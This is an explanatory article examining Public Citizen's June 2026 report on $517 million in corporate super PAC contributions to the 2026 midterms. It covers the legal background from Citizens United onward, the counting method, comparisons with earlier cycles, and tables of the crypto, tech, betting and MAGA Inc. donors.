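# Public Citizen's June 2026 report on $517 million in corporate midterm spending

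## The report and the law behind corporate election money

On June 30, 2026, the advocacy group Public Citizen published *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, a report by research director Rick Claypool on corporate money in United States elections. Claypool found that corporations had put $517 million into the 2026 midterms by the end of March. That was already more than the $461 million for the whole 2024 presidential cycle and nearly three times the $184.1 million for the 2022 midterms. Cryptocurrency, artificial intelligence, Big Tech and online betting companies supplied 57 percent of the 2026 total.

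Most of those companies' money went to super PACs that serve their own industries. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums, including from corporations, and spend them on elections independently of candidates and parties. Claypool calls a super PAC "corporate supremacist" if it puts one business sector's interests above either party or any candidate. In an August follow-up release, Public Citizen (2026) raised the June total to about $650 million after new filings added $129 million.

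The web version of the report is Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026), and the press release is Public Citizen's *Corporate Political Spending Surges to Record-Shattering Levels* (2026). The findings are the same in both.

In campaign finance terms, corporations contributed the $517 million that Claypool writes they "spent." The Congressional Research Service distinguishes contributors, who give money to an entity such as a campaign committee, from spenders, who pay directly for advocacy of a candidate's election or defeat. The $517 million consists of contributions to super PACs and hybrid PACs. A hybrid PAC has two accounts, one that gives limited sums to candidates and one that works like a super PAC. The committees disclosed these contributions to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that collects federal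 political committees' reports on their donors and spending. The committees' own spending is a separate figure. The distinction also matters legally, because the courts allowed corporate expenditures first, and corporate contributions to super PACs became legal only later and by a different route.

### Public Citizen

Ralph Nader, the consumer activist and later Green Party presidential candidate, founded Public Citizen in 1971, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Public Citizen*. The group lobbies, litigates and publishes research on drug safety, trade, energy, consumer protection and money in politics. It says in *About Us* that it has a million members and supporters, takes no corporate or government money and, "with rare exceptions", endorses no candidates.

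Public Citizen has long campaigned against corporate election money. In October 2010, nine months after the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision lifted the ban on corporate election spending, the group called for a constitutional amendment in a release titled *Unmasking a Small Slice of Independent Corporate Spending* (2010). The release also presented an early version of the 2026 analysis. Staff had gone through FEC records and identified about 200 corporate contributors to 29 outside groups. Claypool wrote a report for the decision's tenth anniversary and told Common Dreams (2020) that corporations "appear to have become political piggybanks for the ruling class." The group's website still carries a petition to overturn the ruling.

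On November 12, 2026, nine days after the midterms, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also appear in Public Citizen's June report. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a San Francisco judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models, alleging that the companies are violating California's unfair competition law. Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), links the companies' systems to bioweapons and cyberattacks.

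All this is a reason to read Claypool's adjectives and policy conclusions as advocacy, but it casts less doubt on the individual sums, which come from public filings anyone can look up.

### From the corporate ban to the super PAC

Federal efforts to limit corporate money in elections go back to the Tillman Act of 1907. By 2008 the governing statute was the Federal Election Campaign Act, which barred corporations and labor unions from contributing to federal candidates. It also barred them from using their general treasuries to pay for their own political advertising, even if no candidate was involved.

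This second ban covered any message that expressly urged a vote for or against a federal candidate. It also covered "electioneering communications", which the FEC defines as broadcast, cable or satellite messages that refer to a clearly identified federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. A company that wanted to take part had to set up a separate political action committee (PAC) and raise money for it from people such as its executives and shareholders.

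A lawsuit by Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, ended the second ban. In January 2008 the group released *Hillary: The Movie*, about Hillary Clinton, who was then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. It wanted to pay cable companies to offer the film free on demand shortly before the primaries. As a corporation, it risked civil and criminal penalties for doing this, so it sued the FEC. A district court ruled for the commission, finding that the film made sense only as an appeal to vote against Clinton.

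On January 21, 2010, the Supreme Court struck down the federal ban on independent corporate election spending in *Citizens United v. FEC*. The Court could have ruled more narrowly by deciding only whether the ban applied to the film in the case. The vote was 5 to 4, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Constitutionality of Regulating Corporate Expenditures* (2010).

The majority treated the ban as a restriction on political speech, which the government may impose only for a compelling reason and by narrowly tailored means. It then rejected each reason on offer:

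- **Distortion.** In an earlier case, *Austin v. Michigan State Chamber of Commerce*, the Court had accepted that wealth built up with the help of the corporate form could distort elections, since it has little to do with public support for the company's ideas. The majority overruled *Austin*. All speakers, the media included, pay for their speech with money from the marketplace, and the majority held that neither a speaker's wealth nor its corporate identity justifies a limit.
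- **Corruption.** In *Buckley v. Valeo* the Court had allowed limits on contributions but not on overall expenditures, because money spent independently is less likely to be the price of a favor. The majority now held flatly that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption." An independent expenditure is spending that urges a vote for or against a candidate and that the spender does not coordinate with any candidate or party.
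- **Shareholders.** Investors who dislike their company's politics can, in the majority's view, object through the ordinary procedures of corporate democracy.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had misdescribed the dispute. FindLaw's *Citizens United v. FEC Case Summary* quotes him as writing that the question was "how, not if" the group could finance its electioneering. Public Citizen's lobbyist Craig Holman disputed the point about shareholders in the October 2010 release, arguing that the chief executive almost always decides alone and need not even inform shareholders, which makes it hard for them to object.

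The ruling did not change the ban on corporate contributions to candidates. The Court also upheld the disclosure rules, because having to report spending does not stop anyone from speaking.

A company could now buy its own advertisement, but the law on pooling money in a committee changed through a second case. SpeechNow.org was a group of individuals who wanted to combine their money for independent expenditures, and federal law capped what each could give to such a committee at $5,000. In November 2007 the group asked the FEC whether the cap applied to it, but the commission did not have enough members to answer, according to the D.C. Circuit (2010). SpeechNow sued and at first lost. The district court reasoned that a committee speaks as its donors' proxy, so the donors are not speaking themselves, and that nominally independent groups close to the parties could become conduits for corruption.

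On March 26, 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view. The judges wrote that because the Supreme Court had just held that independent expenditures cannot corrupt, contributions to a group making only independent expenditures cannot corrupt either. The government therefore had no anti-corruption interest to weigh against the donors' First Amendment rights. The court struck down the cap but left in place the duties to register as a political committee and to report donors, as the FEC notes in its summary of the case.

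SpeechNow had planned to take money only from individuals, and the decision covered only them. In July 2010, the FEC answered a request from a committee called Commonsense Ten with an advisory opinion, FEC's *AO 2010-11* (2010), which allowed unlimited contributions from corporations and unions as well. The commission relied on the two rulings together, as it explained again in FEC's *AO 2011-12* (2011). One lets corporations spend without limit on independent expenditures, and the other lets donors give without limit to committees that make only those expenditures.

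Hybrid PACs followed a year later. The National Defense PAC wanted to give to candidates under the usual limits and also raise unlimited money for independent expenditures, without setting up a second committee. It sued in *Carey v. FEC*, and the commission settled. Since October 2011, guidance from the FEC (2011) has allowed any PAC without a corporate or union sponsor to do both if it keeps the money in separate bank accounts, reports both accounts and splits its overheads between them in proportion to their activity.

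Claypool credits *Citizens United* with allowing "direct corporate spending in federal elections", and counts his totals from 2010. This is fair as shorthand, because the later legal steps all depend on that ruling. But the entire $517 million went to committees as contributions, and *SpeechNow*, *Carey* and the FEC's reading of those two cases made such contributions legal. USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition* likewise traces super PACs to *SpeechNow*.

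### What a corporation still may not do

The Code of Federal Regulations' *11 CFR § 114.2* (2021) still bars corporations from contributing to candidates, with a note added to account for *SpeechNow* and *Carey*. The rules for an ordinary American company are as follows.

| Recipient | May a company give from its treasury? | Must the recipient name its donors to the FEC? |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | No | Yes |
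| Political party committee | No | Yes |
| The company's own PAC | Only setup, running and fundraising costs | Yes |
| Hybrid PAC, account for candidates | No | Yes |
| Hybrid PAC, independent account | Yes, without limit | Yes |
| Super PAC | Yes, without limit | Yes |
| Politically active nonprofit or trade association | Yes, without limit | Generally no |

The FEC treats spending that a company coordinates with a campaign as an in-kind contribution, which corporations may not make. Otherwise, a company could get around the ban by letting a candidate direct its advertising budget. Parties face looser rules. On the day Claypool's report came out, the Supreme Court struck down limits on parties' coordinated spending with candidates, according to Common Dreams' *'A Disaster for Democracy'* (2026).

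Foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and corporations chartered by Congress may not give even to a super PAC. The ban on contractors has a weakness, since a large company may hold its government contracts in one subsidiary and make its political contributions from another. The FEC has received a petition to decide whether such sister companies count as a single contractor. In its comments on the petition, the Institute for Free Speech linked the question to an earlier enforcement complaint involving Public Citizen.

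The FEC enforces these rules. It has six seats, filled by presidential nomination and Senate confirmation, and needs four commissioners to act. For most of the 2026 cycle it did not have them. In *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, the reform group Issue One counted 19 months without a functioning commission. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the Senate Rules Committee did not vote to send two nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the full Senate until December 1, four weeks after the midterms. The vote was along party lines. Committees kept filing their reports in the meantime, so Claypool could count contributions from early 2026. But a company or committee unsure of the rules had nobody who could give it a binding answer, as had happened to SpeechNow 18 years earlier.

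### Dark money

The last row of the table covers "dark money", which is election-related money from nonprofit groups that don't have to name their donors. The two relevant kinds of group are named after paragraphs of the tax code. A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare organization, such as Citizens United, and a 501(c)(6) is a business association.

The best-known business association is the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members, according to Claypool, include Meta, Microsoft and IBM. Companies pay money to the Chamber, which buys political advertising. The public can see that the Chamber bought an advertisement, but not which members' money paid for it. The Chamber supported Citizens United before the Supreme Court, and in the autumn of 2010 it announced plans to spend $75 million on that year's elections. Claypool's report for the tenth anniversary put the Chamber's spending at $143 million,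 by far the most of any trade group.

Dark money can also reach super PACs, even though they must name their donors. In 2025 the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, received $35 million from One Nation, an affiliated nonprofit. That was about a third of what it raised, according to Issue One figures published by Raw Story. The super PAC complied with the law by listing One Nation as the donor. Any corporate money in that $35 million is missing from Claypool's total, which counts only what for-profit companies gave under their own names.

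## How Public Citizen counted the $517 million

Claypool describes his method in a three-sentence note below the key findings. He used FEC records for the 2026 cycle and data from OpenSecrets, a research group that classifies the same records, for the 2010 to 2024 cycles. He then added up contributions of $5,000 or more from for-profit corporations to super PACs and hybrid PACs to get the disclosed corporate total.

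Before adding up the total, Public Citizen had to decide which entries in the records were corporate. That is the harder step, and the note leaves out how Public Citizen did it.

### From FEC records to a total

The FEC's records do not separate companies from people. The FEC's *Partnership and LLC contributions* tells committees to report money from partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs) on the same line as money from individuals. Anyone who wants a corporate total therefore has to go through the donors' names. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Public Citizen filtered the records by hand for corporate donors and removed duplicates between executives and their firms.

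Duplicates arise because a committee sometimes has to list the same money twice. The FEC's *Partnership contributions* gives the example of a firm owned equally by two partners. When the firm gives a candidate $2,000, the campaign reports the $2,000 and adds a $1,000 memo entry for each partner. Adding all three lines gives $4,000. Super PAC contributions can be in the millions, so any duplicates left in the data would inflate the total.

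The $5,000 threshold lowers the total very little. Adding one percent to $517 million would take more than a thousand contributions of just under $5,000, and ten companies gave half of the money.

Counting only what for-profit companies give also prevents one kind of double counting. Super PACs often transfer money to each other, but these transfers don't add to the total because the giver is a political committee. Public Citizen counts each corporate dollar once, when the company gives it.

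Claypool then assigned donors to industries and arrived at $294 million, or 57 percent, for cryptocurrency, Big Tech, AI and online betting together. He gives no rule for borderline cases, and there are several:

- Cantor Fitzgerald is a Wall Street firm, but he lists its $10 million under these industries because the firm backs a crypto super PAC and serves as banker to a crypto company. Without it the share would be 55 percent.
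- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, invests in both crypto and AI. Claypool (2024), in *Big Crypto, Big Spending*, listed it among the crypto companies. In 2026 its money makes up most of the Big Tech and AI figure.
- Marathon Digital Holdings mines bitcoin, yet it appears in the appendix under fossil fuels, perhaps through confusion with the oil company Marathon.

None of these choices alters the $517 million.

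The appendix to the full report lists every corporate contributor of $1 million or more to MAGA Inc., the super PAC aligned with President Donald Trump. Its 35 lines add up exactly to the printed total of $113,038,132. (The report's text gives the number as 36 corporations because one line combines two related companies.) The appendix does not cover the other committees, so checking the whole $517 million would mean repeating the work from the FEC's records.

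### One contribution: Tools for Humanity

Tools for Humanity gave $5 million to MAGA Inc. in January 2025, days before Trump's inauguration. The company, founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, has a business built around an orb that scans people's eyes. The super PAC reported the contribution to the FEC, and the Brennan Center's *Unprecedented Big Money Surge for Super PAC Tied to Trump* (2025) lists it among the committee's largest. The Brennan Center is a law and policy institute that favors tighter campaign finance rules.

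The contribution passes every filter because it is far above $5,000, the donor is a for-profit company and the recipient is a super PAC. Its date places it in the 2026 cycle. The FEC works in two-year cycles. Its *Top 50 Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs) by Receipts* for 2024 covers January 1, 2023 to December 31, 2024, so the 2026 cycle opened on January 1, 2025, less than three weeks before the inauguration.

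Claypool labels the company "AI / Crypto" in the appendix but seems to have counted its $5 million contribution only once, under Big Tech and AI. He reports $6 million from that group to MAGA Inc., which equals this contribution plus $1 million from the chipmaker AMD. The $5 million is thus about 8 percent of the Big Tech and AI money and 1 percent of the $517 million.

Tools for Humanity's contribution is hard to describe as midterm money, because the election was 22 months away when it gave and Trump could not run again. According to the Brennan Center, wealthy donors appeared to be using such contributions to curry favor with the new administration, which would have little to do with House and Senate races. If the company had given the money a month earlier, it would have counted toward the 2024 total instead.

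Every cycle starts with some money of this kind, but the 2026 cycle had much more. MAGA Inc. raised $198.9 million between the 2024 election and the end of June 2025. The previous record was $32.5 million, which groups supporting Joe Biden had raised by the same point in 2021. The early money makes the 2026 total too high as a measure of what companies gave because of the midterms, and by more than in earlier cycles.

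### Contributions that committees had not spent

MAGA Inc. still had most of its money a year later. According to the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026), published in February, the super PAC had spent money only on a special House election in Tennessee, which cost it $1.7 million. News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* (2026) put its cash reserves at more than $294 million.

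By the end of March, the super PAC MAGA Inc. had received $120.6 million from corporations, 23 percent of the $517 million. If it kept saving its money through March, well over $100 million of what Claypool calls "spent" had not yet paid for any election activity. So the total is too high as a measure of spending, though it is still a fair measure of what companies contributed.

Claypool would probably reply that unspent money has effects too. In his 2024 report on Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC network, he argued that the network was using the size of its reserves to threaten lawmakers.

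The gap between contributions and spending probably explains part of a disagreement about how much crypto money went into the 2024 elections. In *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (2026), Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the crypto industry, puts the industry's spending in that cycle at $130 million. Claypool says crypto corporations contributed more than $170 million.

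Some of the $517 million may not have gone to federal elections. Win for America, the online betting industry's super PAC, had received $43 million by the end of March, all of it from corporations. The total includes its receipts because it is a federal committee. But Claypool notes that it reportedly planned to concentrate on state legislative races and was passing money to super PACs active in the states, including Win for Pennsylvania.

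Removing all $43 million would leave about $474 million, 3 percent more than in 2024. That is an extreme assumption, since some of the money may have gone to federal races and the 2024 total may also include state money. Still, the June claim of a new record was less secure than the headline suggests. This uncertainty no longer mattered by August, when Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) put the total at $646 million, 40 percent above 2024.

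### Comparisons with earlier cycles

The table shows Claypool's totals beside an older OpenSecrets count, which covers only super PACs and is no longer updated. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Election cycle | Claypool's total | OpenSecrets' older count | 2026 total (to March) as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 40 |
| 2012 | 84.9 | 84.8 | 6.1 |
| 2014 | 31.9 | 29.9 | 16 |
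| 2016 | 117.9 | 116.1 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | 71.7 | 70.7 | 7.2 |
| 2020 | 111.4 | | 4.6 |
| 2022 | 184.1 | | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 461.5 | | 1.12 |
| 2026, to March | 517.5 | | |

The main ratios in the June report are correct. The 2026 total was 12 percent above the 2024 total and 2.8 times the 2022 total, which Claypool rounds to "nearly triple." He also puts it at nearly one third of the $1.58 billion that corporations had given since *Citizens United*. That $1.58 billion is slightly too low. His figures for the nine cycles add up to $1.594 billion, and they match $1.58 billion only if 2010 is left out, but the share is about a third either way.

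A bigger problem is that the 2026 total covers 15 months and the 2024 total covers 24, so comparing them understates the growth. Claypool's earlier report allows a better comparison. He counted $248 million in corporate contributions for the 2024 cycle, using the same $5,000 threshold and kinds of committee. The web version of Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* gives the cutoff as June 30, 2024. The matching figure for 2026 is the August total of $646 million, which includes the second-quarter filings.

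At the same point in the cycle, corporations had therefore given 2.6 times as much as two years earlier, a far more striking result than the 12 percent in the June headline. Much of a cycle's money can also arrive late, as it did in 2024, when 46 percent came in after June. By October 29, 2026, the total for the new cycle had reached $737 million, according to Public Citizen's *Corporations Pour Record-Smashing $737 Million Into 2026 Midterms* (2026).

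The change of data source between 2024 and 2026 could skew the comparison in either direction. OpenSecrets treats a donor as a corporation or LLC if it is not an individual, a political committee, a tribe, a union, a trust or a political nonprofit. Public Citizen's staff classified donors themselves for 2026 and may have been stricter or looser.

It is hard to say how much this matters, but sorting the same records twice does not always give the same total. In August 2024, Claypool put all corporate contributions since 2010 at $884 million. Subtracting the $248 million for the unfinished 2024 cycle leaves about $636 million for the cycles through 2022. In the June 2026 report, the same cycles add up to $615 million, and Claypool does not explain the difference. An error of 3 or 4 percent would be significant compared with a 12 percent increase, but it could not account for a total 2.6 times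 as large.

Claypool does not adjust for inflation, which makes the growth look larger than it was. If prices rose 3 percent a year, the 2024 total would be about $490 million in 2026 dollars, and the June increase would shrink from 12 percent to about 6 percent. The share of all money since 2010 would fall from about 32 percent to 29 percent.

### LLCs and investment firms

The category "for-profit corporation" is hard to apply to LLCs, because an LLC may be a subsidiary of a tobacco company, a small business or an account one rich person uses to pay for things. Under the FEC's rules in *Partnership and LLC contributions*, an LLC counts as a corporation if it has chosen to be taxed as one or has publicly traded shares. It counts as a partnership if it has chosen to be taxed as one or has made no choice, and its contributions then count partly as the partners' own. If one person owns an LLC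 that has not chosen to be taxed as a corporation, its contributions legally come from that person.

An LLC's name reveals none of this. According to a document in the FEC's enforcement files, a committee is unlikely to know the tax status of a company that sends it money. The LLC has to supply the details. If it does not, the committee can meet its duty by asking for them, for instance with the questionnaire in the FEC's *Commission adopts sample donor response form for contributions by LLCs* (2025).

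Committees sometimes attribute LLC contributions incorrectly. The LobbyComply Blog, which covers lobbying and campaign finance rules, describes a super PAC that attributed two contributions only to the LLCs that sent them, without getting the information it needed about the people behind them. Several FEC commissioners responded that the attribution rules also apply to super PACs. If a committee names an LLC when it should have named the owner, a personal contribution can be counted as corporate and inflate the total.

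OpenSecrets recorded $326 million in corporate money between 2010 and mid-2019, of which $88 million, or 27 percent, came from LLCs and similar entities. That share is much too high as an estimate of personal money counted as corporate, because many LLCs are ordinary parts of large companies. For example, Altria Client Services LLC, which gave MAGA Inc. $1 million, belongs to the tobacco company Altria.

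In the June appendix, Claypool labels one contributor, EWB Services LLC, an "Individual / Family Spending Vehicle" and puts three others under "Unknown / Private." Together the four gave MAGA Inc. $4.5 million, or 4 percent of the money in the appendix. In 2024 he used a similar category for companies that seemed to exist mainly to serve their owners' interests. Their contributions came to $41.4 million, about 5 percent of all corporate contributions since 2010. He evidently knows that some companies may be vehicles for their owners, but he still counts their money as corporate.

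In 2012, two Tennessee companies, Specialty Group and Kingston Pike Development, gave $12.1 million to the super PAC of the conservative group FreedomWorks. Both companies were formed that September, shortly before the contributions, according to Public Citizen's *Corporations United* (2020). The money reportedly came from Richard Stephenson, the founder of a chain of cancer hospitals and a FreedomWorks board member. If so, he supplied about a seventh of the money the table lists as corporate for 2012.

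Whether money from an investment firm's owners counts as corporate depends mainly on which account they use. In mid-2024 Claypool reported that the founders of Andreessen Horowitz had given Fairshake $44 million and that the twins Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss, who founded the crypto exchange Gemini, had given it $5 million. He treated both sums as personal money and left them out of the corporate total. In the 2026 cycle Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million to Leading the Future, the largest AI-industry super PAC network, and Winklevoss Capital Fund LLC gave $21.3 million to a super PAC that the twins had set up. The $517 million total includes both contributions because they came from firms.

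Some of the growth since 2024 may therefore come from the same people giving through their companies instead of personally. Adding the $49 million in personal contributions to the mid-2024 total raises it from $248 million to $297 million. The increase by mid-2026 then falls from 2.6 times to about 2.2 times, which is still large.

A privately held company's politics were never easy to distinguish from its owner's. Public Citizen found that only four of the 20 largest corporate donors of the 2010s had publicly traded shares, and that all 20 companies' political giving mirrored that of the people who controlled them. The owners are not always rich individuals. Amalgamated Bank belongs to a labor union, and its $25.7 million in contributions since 2010, mostly in support of Democrats, also counts as corporate.

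### Money outside the count

Claypool says his total probably understates corporate election spending, mainly because it leaves out dark money. Nobody can measure that part for 2026, but Public Citizen's 2020 report gives some sense of its size. That report included $226 million in election spending by 30 trade associations over ten years, which made its total 72 percent larger than the $313 million in disclosed corporate contributions alone.

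This method was rough, as Public Citizen acknowledged, partly because some of the associations' money came from individuals. The 2026 count excludes trade associations, which makes it more reliable but narrower. The 2020 headline figure of $539 million is therefore not directly comparable with the $517 million.

The count also misses any corporate money that reaches super PACs through nonprofits such as One Nation. Another nonprofit, Securing American Greatness, gave MAGA Inc. more than $21 million in 2025, according to the Brennan Center.

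The total also leaves out money that companies give directly to state-level committees, including $65 million from Meta. This is inconsistent with the treatment of Win for America, because contributions to a federal super PAC count in full even if it then sends the money to the states. Leaving out the state contributions lowers the total as a measure of all corporate election money, while counting federal contributions that go on to the states raises it as a measure of money for federal races.

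Personal contributions from owners and executives are a larger omission. The pipeline company Energy Transfer and its chief executive, Kelcy Warren, each gave MAGA Inc. $12.5 million, but the report's total includes only the company's contribution. Because the report counts corporate money, its total can't show how much an industry and its leaders gave together.

Individuals have supplied most super PAC money since 2010. Corporations and LLCs accounted for 6 percent of what super PACs raised between 2010 and mid-2019, according to OpenSecrets. Billionaires had contributed more than $433 million in the 2026 cycle by March 1, according to an analysis by the progressive group Americans for Tax Fairness, reported by Fortune (2026).

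Eight months before the midterms, White estimated that the crypto industry had directed at least $288 million toward them, while Claypool's figure for crypto corporations at the end of March was $189 million.

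## Who gave the money, who received it and how the total grew

Cryptocurrency companies had contributed $189 million by the end of March 2026, according to Claypool. That is more than all corporations together gave for the 2022 midterms. The table shows his figures by industry. The row for other industries is the total minus the three groups he names.

| Industry | Contributed through March 2026 | Share of total | Part that went to the industry's own super PAC |
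|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | $189 million | 37% | $82.6 million (Fairshake) |
| Big Tech and AI | $60 million | 12% | $50.1 million (Leading the Future) |
| Online betting | $45.6 million | 9% | $43 million (Win for America) |
| All other industries | about $223 million | 43% | |
| Total | $517.5 million | | $175.7 million |

The other industries together gave more than crypto did, but Claypool says much less about them. About $58 million of their money went to MAGA Inc., and he lists most of the companies that gave it. He names neither the givers nor the recipients of the remaining money, roughly $165 million, which is almost a third of the $517 million total. It presumably includes a lot of ordinary corporate giving to the two parties' congressional super PACs.

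### Ten companies, half the money

Claypool's ten largest contributors from crypto, tech and betting gave $262 million, half of everything corporations contributed.

| Company | Total | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | $51.65 million | Leading the Future, $50 million |
| Ripple Labs | $49.6 million | Fairshake and affiliates, $48.5 million |
| Crypto.com | $38.6 million | MAGA Inc., $35 million |
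| Coinbase | $35.2 million | Fairshake, $33 million |
| Winklevoss Capital Fund and Gemini | $25.7 million | Digital Freedom Fund, $21.3 million |
| FanDuel | $21.5 million | Win for America, $19.5 million |
| DraftKings | $20 million | Win for America, $19.5 million |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | $10 million | Fellowship PAC, $10 million |
| Blockchain.com | $5 million | MAGA Inc., $5 million |
| Tools for Humanity | $5 million | MAGA Inc., $5 million |

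This top ten covers only three sectors, so it leaves out some larger contributors from other sectors. Energy Transfer, which gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., would rank eighth. Two related healthcare companies, Extremity Care and Buco One, gave $7.5 million together and would also make the list. With those changes, the ten largest known contributors account for at least $272 million, or 53 percent of the total.

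The first five businesses in the table gave a total of $201 million, more than all the country's corporations combined gave for the previous midterms. If a few of their owners changed their minds, the national total could rise or fall by tens of millions of dollars.

Claypool also labels each recipient by political lean. Of the $262 million, about $170 million went to the three industries' own super PACs, which he labels "corporate", and $89 million went to Republican committees. Democratic committees got about $2 million, so Republican committees received more than 40 times as much.

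### Crypto's two strategies

Ripple, a payments company closely tied to the cryptocurrency XRP, and the crypto exchange Coinbase together gave Fairshake $81.5 million, nearly all of its corporate money. Fairshake received $135 million in contributions in the cycle, 60 percent of it from corporations.

Coinbase gave $33 million to Fairshake and split most of the rest evenly between the two parties. It gave $500,000 to each party's main Senate super PAC and $500,000 to each party's main House super PAC, for a total of $2 million. Companies conventionally give to both parties to stay on good terms with whoever wins.

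Other crypto donors gave almost entirely to Republicans. Crypto.com, an exchange listed in the filings as Foris Dax, gave 91 percent of its money to MAGA Inc. and nearly all the rest to other Republican committees. The Winklevoss twins set up the Digital Freedom Fund to support only Republicans they consider friendly to the industry. Their firms funded it and gave another $4.4 million to MAGA Inc. White found that the twins, who had backed Fairshake in 2024, gave it nothing in the new cycle, and attributes the new committees to apparent frustration with Fairshake's strategy of backing candidates from both parties.

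Fellowship PAC, another of these new committees, got nearly all of its money by the end of March from Cantor Fitzgerald, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used to run and his sons now run. The PAC is reportedly led by the top lobbyist for Tether, a crypto company that uses Cantor as its banker. The PAC had promised to spend at least $100 million but had taken in only $11 million. In February, White asked the committee about its funding and its plans for the midterms and got no reply.

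The companies in the table that favored Republican committees (Crypto.com, the Winklevoss firms, Cantor Fitzgerald and Blockchain.com) gave those committees about $79 million, nearly as much as the $81.5 million that Ripple and Coinbase gave Fairshake. A large part of the crypto industry's money was therefore going to one party by 2026, although Claypool presents crypto as the industry that invented putting business ahead of party.

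### Betting companies and the states

FanDuel and DraftKings, the two big online sports betting companies, each gave Win for America $19.5 million. Together they supplied $39 million of its $43 million. Fairshake and Leading the Future, by contrast, also took money from rich individuals.

FanDuel split another $2 million equally among the same four congressional super PACs that Coinbase supported. DraftKings gave $500,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund and nothing to its Democratic counterpart. Almost all the industry's federal contributions went to a committee focused on state politics.

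Sports betting companies have the most at stake at the state level, because states decide whether betting is legal and how heavily to tax it. Win for America spent heavily on Pennsylvania races after a push there to raise taxes on online betting to fund public transportation, Common Dreams reported. The industry's money also went into 34 legislative races ahead of a primary that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution covered in May.

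### Who gave to MAGA Inc.

MAGA Inc. received more corporate money than any other committee. Trump's allies launched it to support the candidates he endorsed in the 2022 midterms, and it became the leading super PAC behind his 2024 campaign. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $342 million for the new cycle, 35 percent of it from corporations. Its largest individual donors included the Republican megadonor Diane Hendricks, who gave $25 million, and the investor Jeff Yass, who gave $16 million.

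The next table groups the corporate contributions of $1 million or more by industry. It follows Claypool's labels, except that it counts Marathon Digital under crypto.

| Industry | Contributions to MAGA Inc. | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | $54.7 million | Crypto.com, Blockchain.com, Gemini, Ondo Finance and eight others |
| Fossil fuels | $13.5 million | Energy Transfer, Continental Resources |
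| Healthcare | $12.5 million | Extremity Care and Buco One, UnitedHealthcare |
| AI and other technology | $7.0 million | Tools for Humanity, AMD, RapidX Labs |
| Finance | $6.8 million | United Wholesale Mortgage, HealthEquity |
| Tobacco | $5.0 million | Reynolds American, Altria, Juul |
| Family vehicles and unknown | $4.5 million | Four companies |
| Food and agriculture | $4.0 million | Florida Crystals, Taylor Fresh Foods, Prosperity Farms |
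| Firearms | $2.0 million | Alpha Foxtrot |
| Real estate | $2.0 million | Transatlantic Group, TG Holdings |
| Private prisons | $1.0 million | GEO Reentry Services |
| Total | $113.0 million | |

Crypto companies gave nearly half of MAGA Inc.'s corporate money, and Crypto.com alone gave 29 percent. The rest came from a wide range of industries, many of which depend heavily on federal decisions. Tobacco companies need federal regulators to let them sell new products, for example, and health insurers earn a good part of their revenue from Medicare. The contributions are consistent with an attempt to win the administration's favor, but the filings cannot establish that any company got something in return.

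Twenty of the 35 entries in Claypool's appendix are for exactly $1 million. That looks like a standard request from the fundraisers and suggests that many of these companies were paying to be listed as supporters, without a particular Senate or House race in mind. UnitedHealthcare, like Tools for Humanity, gave its $5 million between the 2024 election and the inauguration.

### Did the money go "primarily" to industry super PACs?

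In its June press release, Public Citizen wrote that the new corporate spending "is going primarily to corporate supremacist super PACs." Whether this is right depends on which corporate spending Public Citizen means.

The claim holds if it refers only to money from crypto, tech and betting companies, as it does in the full report. Fairshake, Leading the Future and Win for America together received 60 percent of that money. The share varied widely by industry. Betting companies gave 94 percent of their money to their own super PAC, Big Tech and AI companies gave about 83 percent to theirs, and crypto companies gave only 44 percent to Fairshake.

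The claim is wrong for corporate money as a whole. The three committees received 34 percent of the $517 million. Adding the Digital Freedom Fund and Fellowship PAC, which also exist to promote crypto, raises that to 40 percent. Claypool labels both of them Republican.

The press release and the report also place MAGA Inc. second, behind the industry super PACs. That ranking works only if the three count as one recipient with $175 million. Compared one by one, MAGA Inc. received 46 percent more corporate money than Fairshake and more than twice as much as Leading the Future:

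| Committee | Corporate contributions through March 2026 | Share of all corporate contributions | Corporate share of the committee's own receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGA Inc. | $120.6 million | 23% | 35% |
| Fairshake | $82.6 million | 16% | 60% |
| Leading the Future | $50.1 million | 10% | 67% |
| Win for America | $43 million | 8% | 100% |

The largest single recipient of corporate money was a committee that serves one politician. Industry super PACs were a newer development and accounted for much of the growth, but they received about a third of the corporate money, a smaller share than the press release suggests.

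### From $517 million to $737 million

Public Citizen updated the total twice before the election. The first update, *Corporate Money in the 2026 Midterms Surges to $650 Million*, came out on August 27, and the second on October 29.

| Published | Corporate total | Compared with all of 2024 | From crypto, tech and betting | To MAGA Inc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | $517 million | +12% | $294 million (57%) | $120.6 million (23%) |
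| August 27 | $646 million | +40% | | |
| October 29 | $737 million | +60% | $391 million (53%) | about $140 million (19%) |

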